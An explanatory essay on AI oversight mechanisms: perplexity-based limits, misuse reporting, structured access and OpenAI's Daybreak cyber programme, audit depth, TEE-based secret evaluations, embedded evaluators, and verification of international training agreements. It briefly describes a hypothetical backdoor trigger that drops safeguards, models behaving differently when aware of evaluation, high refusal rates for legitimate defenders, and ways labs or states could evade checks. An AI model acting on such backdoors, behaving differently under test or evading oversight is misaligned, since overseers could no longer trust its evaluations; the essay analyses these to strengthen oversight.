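In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a figure that every developer could report. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these models.

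Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he hasn't named a first limit or a date.

Publishing a model's perplexity reveals nothing about users and fairly little about how the model works, although OpenAI admits that it shows competitors where the company stands. The measure's main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the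 progress came from later training and from models that reason step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's measurement, because it used internal code that they don't have. Microsoft got permission to use the same test and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because their models divide text into tokens the same way, but Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, noted that other developers' models don't. He suggested measuring prediction per byte of text instead.

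Developers now like to report low scores, but a binding limit would lead them to prefer higher ones, which they could get by testing an early version of the model. An independent body would have to choose the test text, keep it secret and check that the model it scores is the one the company uses.

### When reporting discourages looking

A company that must report every incident it finds can report fewer by looking less. De Mello Barreto raises this problem about reporting duties that cover only what companies discover, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. He compares it to encrypted messaging, where a company can't report illegal material it can't see. AI companies might similarly move their models onto users' own devices, where they would see less.

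Differences in how well companies detect misuse can greatly change the totals they report. Suppose two chatbots each have 200 serious misuse attempts a month. One company's filter finds 180 of them and the other's finds 20. The company with the weaker filter looks nine times safer, so it will get fewer questions from regulators and journalists. Requiring companies to publish how they search for misuse, and how well the search works, would help more than requiring another total.

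An auditor can measure that detection rate with staged attempts like those in the previous section. If the first company counted 90 of 100 staged attempts and the second counted 10, the auditor divides the first company's total of 180 by 0.9 and the second's total of 20 by 0.1, and gets 200 for both. The result still depends on which tricks the testers try.

Random sampling can show whether reviewers are dismissing real cases. If 1% of dismissals were wrong, checking 300 of them would usually turn up at least one mistake. Random sampling is much less useful for finding attempts that no filter flagged. If an auditor checked 10,000 random users and found nothing, there could still be about 30,000 dangerous users among 100 million. The auditor would also have read 10,000 people's private conversations, unless software screened them first.

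Neither method works if the company keeps no records to sample. The bank-style record-keeping that De Mello Barreto suggests would make it harder for the company to ignore problems, but it would also require the company to store conversations that a less intrusive service would delete.

Protected whistleblowing exposes no users, because an engineer can tell a regulator that managers switched off a filter before the quarterly count without handing over any conversations. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, and Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass protections too. Whistleblowing works only if someone inside the company knows about the problem, so it is better at exposing a company that hid its incidents than one that never built a way to find them.

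## Can controlled access replace both open release and full inspection?

An overseer who doubts a company's figures may want to test the model directly. The company could hand over a copy, but anyone who holds a copy can remove its safeguards, pass it on or lose it to a thief. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use or study it through a channel it controls. This could let the public use a model that would be too dangerous to release and let testers check a model whose owner won't give them a copy.

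Under controlled access, a developer can let people use an AI model without giving them the model file. Some biology laboratories already do this with machines that print DNA. They screen each order, send the customer the DNA and keep the machine.

The developer controls use by training the model to refuse some requests, or by vetting users and limiting what they may do. It also has to stop people from undoing those controls, mostly by keeping the weights and training code private.

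Releasing only part of a model rarely works. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't get anything out of it until they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they had the full working model. A developer also can't recall a file it has published, but it can switch off a function on its own server as soon as the function proves dangerous.

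| Option | Restriction on users | Intrusion on users |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Almost none | None by the developer, if people run the model on their own machines |
| Structured access | Some uses or users blocked | The provider can see who asks and what they ask |
| Withholding the model | Nobody outside can use it | None |

Structured access restricts people less than withholding the model but intrudes on them more, as the logged service did compared with the ban earlier. Shevlane left open how a provider could monitor users and still respect their privacy. The TEE filters and customer-held logs described earlier are partial solutions.

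### Vetted users for hacking tools

Cybersecurity shows why a provider might check the user's identity as well as the conversation. A penetration tester, hired to break into a client's network and find its weak points, asks a chatbot the same questions as a criminal. The tester has the client's permission, but a filter can't detect that, so one strict enough to stop the criminal also stops the tester. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates when OpenAI offered vetted users a more permissive model in August 2026.

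OpenAI's programme for these users is called Daybreak. As of November 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access:

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with the usual refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work, but not on Astra |
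| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on Astra, plus specialised hacking models; the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

An individual who wants access to Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. OpenAI may also ask about their planned work, and can still refuse. Its help page doesn't list the identity documents it accepts. Rosa Del Mar's *Cyber-Specialized Model Variant And Policy Tuning* (2026), a secondhand digest from April, reported that applicants submitted a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. That procedure may have changed. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI also relies on monitoring and "legal attestations", meaning signed promises about how people will use the models.

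Daybreak is less restrictive than a ban on advanced hacking functions, but more intrusive. A ban would stop every legitimate tester but wouldn't require anyone to show identification. Under Daybreak, only people who apply for access have to do so, not everyone who uses ChatGPT. This resembles the selective, voluntary screening that Childress and colleagues prefer in public health, although a freelancer whose competitors all use the tools may feel they have to apply.

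A less intrusive version seems possible. A professional body could check a tester's identity and qualifications and issue a pseudonym, like the ones described earlier for age checks. After misuse, a court could order the body to reveal the tester's name. Neither a pseudonym nor a passport shows that a particular client agreed to a particular test, so OpenAI mostly has to take the user's word for that either way.

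An organisation can give up its anonymity to get access to a model and still keep its conversations fairly private. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, but an organisation that has zero retention can use GPT-6 Cyber if it sets up Private Safety Processing, which looks for dangerous patterns without showing staff the text. Anthropic also monitors the use of its strongest models more closely, through its 30-day retention rule for the Mythos and Fable series.

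The people Daybreak leaves out may matter for security. In April 2026 its participants included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and NVIDIA, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. A volunteer who maintains free software that those banks depend on can apply for Blue, which covers sorting through reported flaws and checking repairs, but not for Red, which covers building a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI says a few individuals may have access to Red as an exception. If the aim is to fix flaws before criminals find them, shutting the volunteer out of Red makes the programme less effective as well as more restrictive.

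### How deeply a tester can look

Testers' access ranges from typing questions into the model to reading the developer's records. Each increase in access lets testers learn more about the model and exposes more of the developer's secrets.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers | How it behaves on the prompts someone tried |
| Probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each word | Answers it nearly gave |
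| Fine-tuning | The ability to retrain the model further | Whether a hidden ability comes back |
| Weights and internal activity | The numbers inside the model as it works | Possible causes of behaviour that the answers don't reveal |
| Records and staff | Training data, earlier versions, test results, interviews | How the behaviour arose and whether the company looked for it |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for the claim in their title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. "Black-box" access is the top row of the table. They also discuss methods that can use a model's internals, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), adversarial attacks and fine-tuning.

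Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that queries miss. A model that doesn't explain how to culture a pathogen may lack the information, or it may contain it and refuse to give it. If a little fine-tuning brings the answer back, the model already contained the information, and a thief who stole the weights could extract it the same way.

Some behaviour is almost impossible to find by prompting a model. Suppose someone secretly trained a model to drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contained a certain sequence of five words from a list of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. Searching the training data might reveal the sequence in an afternoon.

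On the other side, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least query access. Queries let auditors observe what a system does instead of relying on documents, which can be inaccurate. They also work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since query access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

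The weak point in the case for queries is the assumption that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that, without deeper access, outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about whether humans can keep control of a model. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the problem is real. Deeper access won't solve all of it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may be of little use outside the settings in which researchers tested the model.

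The least-restrictive-means rule suggests giving evaluators only the access they need to check a particular claim. Someone checking whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Welsh than in English needs only to query it. Checking whether a model hides its abilities probably requires more access, but not necessarily a copy of the model. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internal activity, and the developer could run it and send back the results.

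### Secret tests on a secret model

Shevlane's arrangement still lets the developer see the test. The developer may then train its next model on the questions, perhaps by accident, and that model will score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

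A trusted execution environment can let an evaluator test a model without the evaluator seeing the model or the model's owner seeing the test. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. The test took under two hours once everything was in place. But it was a rehearsal, since the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were also public. Trask and colleagues add that the test used only five rows of the dataset.

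In 2026 Google, OpenMined and several partners repeated the exercise with real secrets. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with a TEE. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties check the machine's attestation.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and any code needed for the test.
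4. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The TEE runs the test, sends the results to whichever party they agreed on, and shuts down.

The fourth step is awkward because the code may itself contain trade secrets. The design lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the TEE, so the evaluator can be confident that the hidden code won't leak the questions, even without reading it.

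The developer's model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test on harmful content in the local context. Both tests worked, which shows that the method is possible, but the paper gives no safety scores, so readers can't tell how safe the model is.

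Trask and colleagues admit to several shortcuts. Google's code used proprietary functions that the approved list couldn't cover, and removing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact build of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These shortcuts matter more because Google owned both the cloud and the model, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google. The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user. The set-up still protects against accidental leaks, which are a large part of the problem, but it protects less against deliberate ones. An evaluator who distrusted Google could ask to use another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust that company with its weights.

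The paper cites NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra computation. Legal and code review took the participants more time than the encryption did. The trial ran on one AI chip, but the largest models need many, and nobody has yet demonstrated the same procedure on a cluster.

The pilot kept the questions private, but the evaluators still saw only the model's answers. A later version could run tests of the model's internal activity inside the TEE and release only the results. The developer would have to make sure those results didn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the weights.

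### Evaluators inside the company

A test of a finished model can't show whether engineers ignored a warning during training. Bank regulators face a similar problem, so they keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic drew this comparison when it let outside evaluators in, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and a company could apparently keep that pledge while giving evaluators much less access than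 Amodei and Altman had offered.

Negotiations over the details were difficult. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, and OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI differ considerably:

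| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
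| Publishing | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or architectural details of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Keeping customer data off limits protects users, who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. Excluding architectural details is harder to judge because a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks, as one person told Reuters. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

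OpenAI's pilot falls short of its promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but says the terms don't amount to employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to confirm it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list (NPR).

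Von Arx is right that messages between colleagues could reveal problems nobody thought to report. But full access to Slack would expose employees' complaints about their managers and news about their health. METR has proposed private interviews with any employee who agrees to talk, which would be less intrusive. OpenAI could also share the channels where staff discuss training and safety, but not direct messages. Requiring Apollo to involve OpenAI before it talks to an unapproved employee protects the company from leaks, but discourages the employees with the most to report from talking.

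That worry grew in October, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired over their communications with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The word "evaluator" also covers quite different jobs. Of OpenAI's other three partners, METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. The third, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz reasonably compares this to contract work.

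Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Not all of its partners meet those conditions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Anthropic's lowest access tier, needs the company's approval before publishing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for an embedded team and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

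### Who decides who gets in

In all these arrangements the developer chooses the testers, and in Daybreak it also chooses the users. Shevlane accepts that structured access could concentrate power in developers' hands, but argues that it doesn't have to. Governments could set rules for access, much as they forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and could guarantee outside researchers a minimum level of access. A central organisation could also host models from many developers and make consistent decisions about who may use them.

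Under controlled access, developers would still decide which model testers receive. A company could recognise an auditor's account and quietly give it a better-behaved model. A cryptographic commitment to the weights, combined with attestation of which model is running, would let the auditor check that the public gets the same one. Cryptography cannot force a company to accept an auditor it dislikes. That would require a law such as the EU's, which lets regulators demand access.

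Small research groups may get less access even under fair rules. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) presents structured access as a way for academics to study industry's models, but raises the question of how to keep it from deepening inequalities among academics. It recommends standard procedures for granting access. So far, access has gone to a few established organisations, and only METR has reached Anthropic's top tier. If lawyers and engineers could standardise the TEE procedure, a university group might submit a test without needing an office at the company.

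Supporters of open models have a strong case that openness is the less restrictive option. People who download a model need nobody's permission to use it and can keep every conversation on their own computer. Openness also helps testers, who can run secret questions on their own machines without the setup Google and AVERI needed. But it doesn't give testers the training records unless the developer also publishes them.

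Shevlane replies that open release gives people the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. He also doubts that open release helps the weak most, since an employer can use AI to monitor workers who have no power to demand the same of their employer. This is a good answer to the claim that open release spreads power evenly, but open release can still be less restrictive and less intrusive for users.

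The rule therefore favours open release unless controlled access would prevent harm better. Vetting and monitoring users achieve little if criminals can download an equally capable model. If they can't, and the model would greatly help someone attack a hospital's network, open release fails the equal-effectiveness condition. A company that restricts a model should have to show which case applies, and outside testers with enough access could check.

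The answer changes as downloadable models improve, so restrictions should loosen over time. OpenAI may already be loosening its own. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the later GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, and the company says it is working on reducing refusals for them on Astra too.

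## Can rival states check AI training without inspecting it?

A government can order its own AI companies to admit testers, but it can't order a rival's companies to do so. If the United States and China each want to know whether the other is training a very powerful model, they have to agree on what to reveal. Foreign inspectors with unrestricted access to a data centre could learn trade secrets, read customers' conversations and perhaps come across military work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to show a rival what AI chips are doing without revealing the models, data or code.

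Suppose the two states agree to declare in advance every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither has to train less, so the agreement restricts them very little, but both get some warning. Daley uses a similar agreement as a test case in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy. The agreement would work only if both sides valued the warning. A state that expected to win a permanent lead would prefer surprise, and better checks wouldn't change its mind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more restrictive agreement that would limit the scale of training. It would also depend on verification, because the parties don't trust each other.

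### Three things to check

State A declares run 14, which will use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, about as fast as NVIDIA's H100. Real training runs more slowly, so at 40% of the peak the run takes about 87 days. State B then has three questions, adapted here from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

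- **Is the declaration accurate?** State A may have used more compute than it said, or different data.
- **Does the declared run obey the rules?** In this agreement, State A only has to announce the run before it starts. Other agreements might require it to test the model for help with biological weapons before releasing it.
- **Has State A left anything out?** It could hide a second run in a data centre that State B knows about, or build one that State B doesn't.

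A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question State B is worst at answering, so a perfect check of run 14 does little good if nobody looks for run 15.

### Committed records

At regular intervals during run 14, the developer saves a copy of the partly trained model. It sends State B a fingerprint of that copy and fingerprints of the code and data used since the previous copy. These fingerprints stop State A from changing the record after it learns which parts State B wants to check.

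As with any commitment, the record could still be false from the start. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting evidence from the data centre's cables as well:

1. Every connection into or out of a group of AI chips passes through a network tap, a small device that copies traffic. Guards and inspectors make sure that no cable bypasses it.
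2. The tap takes a fingerprint of each block of traffic and sends only the fingerprints to State B.
3. State A keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of what each block contained.
4. State A computes the same fingerprints from its own copy. If the tap has sent anything else, the two sets won't match.
5. State B later picks some blocks at random, and State A has to produce them in a sealed facility.

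Neither state trusts the other's electronics, so the only parts both have to inspect are simple ones, such as a glass splitter that gives each side an identical copy of the tap's output. State A also passes the light signal through a relay that turns it into electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. The relay can send fingerprints in batches to disguise their timing.

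The taps copy all the traffic, including what users type to chatbots. State B never sees these conversations, but State A has to keep them, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as State B may make requests. That conflicts with the private chat services described earlier, which delete conversations when the user leaves. Cankaya wants evidence this detailed so that the system can also detect banned uses of permitted models. Checking an agreement that covers only training doesn't require knowing what users asked, and such an agreement could set a short deadline for State B's requests so that companies could delete conversations within days.

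### Rerunning samples

Training is a long chain of steps. Anyone with a saved copy of the model, the next batch of data and the code should be able to produce the next saved copy. If the developer divides run 14 into 10,000 segments, State B can choose 300 at random and have a computer in the sealed facility repeat them. The computer first checks that the data match the earlier fingerprints, then compares its results with State A's.

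As in the earlier example of checking a filter, 300 random checks would expose a false rate of 1% about 95% of the time. Repeating 300 segments would take 3% of the compute used in the original run. According to Cankaya, catching a false rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. For this run, that would be 30% of the original compute. Shorter segments would need less.

Both states have to trust the facility, because the developer's most valuable secrets go into it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together. Baker and colleagues would let State B supply and secure the computers, while State A controls everything that leaves the room, including radio signals and anything staff carry out.

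Cankaya prefers a small sealed room inside State A's own data centre, with at least three computers from separate suppliers. State A trusts one, State B trusts another and a third party trusts the last. No result leaves the room unless all the computers produce it. Each computer can use a fast AI chip that nobody trusts, because a simpler machine gives the chip the inputs but not the answer State A claimed, so a rigged chip can't repeat that answer. State A's secrets never leave the building, but the states have to guard a room in every data centre.

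Even an honest rerun can give a slightly different result, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. On AI chips, the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips process together. Cankaya argues that a developer can make an exact rerun possible by recording these details. He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, when it answers prompts, which is much easier than repeating a training run spread over a thousand chips.

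If the facility tolerates small differences instead, a cheating developer may be able to hide something in them. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fake saved copies that pass a partial rerun without having done the training. Researchers have tests for some of these fakes but not yet all.

The states would also have to agree on what to do when a rerun fails. The cause could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if State B treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter State A from cheating if it can blame every mismatch on a bug. Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the sealed room, but proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes 803 seconds, according to a figure Cankaya cites.

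### Accounting for the remaining chip time

A successful rerun is good evidence that run 14 took place, but the same chips could also have done something else. The 1,000 chips provide 100,000 chip-days in 100 days, and run 14 accounts for 87,000 of them. If the chips also ran at 40% of peak for the other 13,000 chip-days, they could have performed about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than half the threshold, so this data centre couldn't have hidden a reportable run by itself, although it could have done part of one.

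State A could free more chip time for undeclared training by overstating how long run 14 took. If better code finished the run in 60 days, State A would have 40,000 chip-days left over, enough for a hidden run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. State B therefore has to work out how long the declared run should have taken.

Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors to measure the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. If a chip draws full power while the records show it as idle, the discrepancy needs explaining. These measurements reveal little about the content of the work, which makes them less intrusive than reading the code but also less precise. Baker and colleagues think the measurements suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of compute doesn't matter much.

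Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise the training. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal more, but the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the proprietary hardware that connects the chips, and the monitored state would have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic.

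Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the huge updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This measure is restrictive rather than intrusive, because inspectors check the wiring but never see any code. It wouldn't be enough for the agreement described here, though, because 128 chips running at full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about 90 days. The states would need smaller groups or a higher threshold.

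### Counting the chips

None of these checks can find a data centre that State B doesn't know about. Satellites can find some, since large data centres use a lot of power and need cooling, but a state could put one underground or split the training among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips. Few factories can make them, so inspectors could count new chips there, follow them to declared data centres and use cameras to check that they stay. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips until the chips are destroyed, and might exempt people who own only a few. The millions of chips that companies already own are harder to trace.

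Small gaps in the chip count matter because the computation in a training run accumulates over time. If State A has 10,000 chips and State B has accounted for 99% of them, State A could still use the other 100 for a long training run.

- The missing 1% is 100 chips.
- At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

At a more realistic 40% of the peak, the run would take 289 days. Either way, State A could finish an undeclared run within a year while passing every check on the other 9,900 chips.

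The problem grows with the number of chips the country owns. Baker and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that NVIDIA would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. If 1% of 2 million chips went missing, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. To rule out a year-long hidden run of that size, State B would have to account for all but about 32 chips, however many State A owned.

Random checks of the inventory can't provide that much certainty. By the same arithmetic as for the reruns, if State B looked for 300 randomly chosen chips and found them all, about 1% of the listed chips could still be missing. State B would also learn nothing about chips left off the list.

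Raising the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would help, because the 100 missing chips would need more than three years to reach it. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for months. At 40% of peak performance, 5,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a threshold of 10²⁴ requires more precision than these methods were meant to provide. But a higher threshold would also leave more runs undeclared, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Harack and colleagues assume that this progress may be rapid and that training across many small sites will lose little efficiency. If they are right, the states will need increasingly complete inventories to maintain the same level of assurance.

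### People who might talk

Hiding a large training run usually requires many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers might also notice signs of it.

An agreement could let employees see their employer's declarations in confidence and meet State B's representatives regularly in person. An engineer who had worked on run 15 could then report that the employer hadn't declared it. If meetings happened only on request, State A would know that anyone who asked for one probably had something to report. To protect trade secrets, the states could agree in advance on a short list of permitted questions.

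Interviews could catch people who are hiding something, because a group of liars may contradict each other. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. National intelligence agencies could also look for hidden training runs without State A's consent. Their methods include hacking and intercepting messages, so a state that refused a narrow technical check might face more intrusive surveillance that it couldn't control.

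Human sources can reveal a hidden data centre that has no sensors attached, but nobody knows how reliably. State A could reduce the risk of a leak by giving the work to a few carefully vetted people and watching them closely. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know the secret, although State A will still need people to build the data centre.

### How much of the scheme exists

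Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, states could use any one layer to answer all three questions, so one layer could catch a violation that another missed. However, the technical layers need much more work.

| Part of the scheme | Available soon | Still missing |
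|---|---|---|
| Committed records | Fingerprints; commercial network taps | Taps proven against attacks by a state |
| Rerunning samples | Partial reruns of AI workloads | A facility both sides trust; reliable tests for faked records |
| Power and network measurements | Basic measuring equipment | A dependable way to infer what the chips did |
| Chip inventories | Inspectors and cameras | Ownership records for chips already sold |
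| Human sources | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Evidence of how often they would catch a hidden run |

Estimates of how long the missing parts will take vary widely. Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think separate devices such as network taps might take only months to build and install, though they list open questions about cost and scale. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods needed years of research, and that inspectors with more access could often fill the gap in the meantime. In a draft he published to attract criticism, Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%. One part of that system, a device that removes hidden messages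 from network traffic using fixed circuits instead of software, doesn't exist yet.

These assessments aren't fully independent. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford-led report by Harack and colleagues, Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for their comments. The assessments' agreement that verification is possible should therefore count for less than agreement between separate teams would. A team paid to defeat a working prototype would provide better evidence.

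### Hardware that enforces the agreement

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would prevent some violations as well as report them. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart write that the processor could save parts of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip can connect to.

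For the agreement in this example, the processor might keep a running total of the cluster's computations. Before the total reached 10²⁴ FLOP, it would require a digitally signed permit showing that State A had declared the run. Without one, it would cut the chip's connections. The main attraction is that this would also work in a secret data centre. State B wouldn't have to find the missing chips if they couldn't be used to train an undeclared model. It wouldn't work on older chips without the processor.

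FlexHEG could be less intrusive than an inspection, because the processor could do all the checking without sending State B any data. But it is more restrictive, and whoever issues the permits has power over the other side's computers. In a crisis, State B might refuse permits for legal work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Alternatively, State A could issue its own permits while State B watches, so that State B learns about each run but can't stop it.

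Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. A version built into the chips would be harder to protect. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this kind of security hardware from Intel and AMD. A hardware flaw that software couldn't fix could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

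Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. He points out that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering the layout an inspector would examine. His own design avoids this problem by letting each state rely on its own equipment, but it can't enforce anything in a data centre that nobody has found.

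### Checking where a chip is

A simpler device would reveal only a chip's approximate location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make the chip reply any faster than that, but he could extract its secret key and have another computer in Singapore answer for it.

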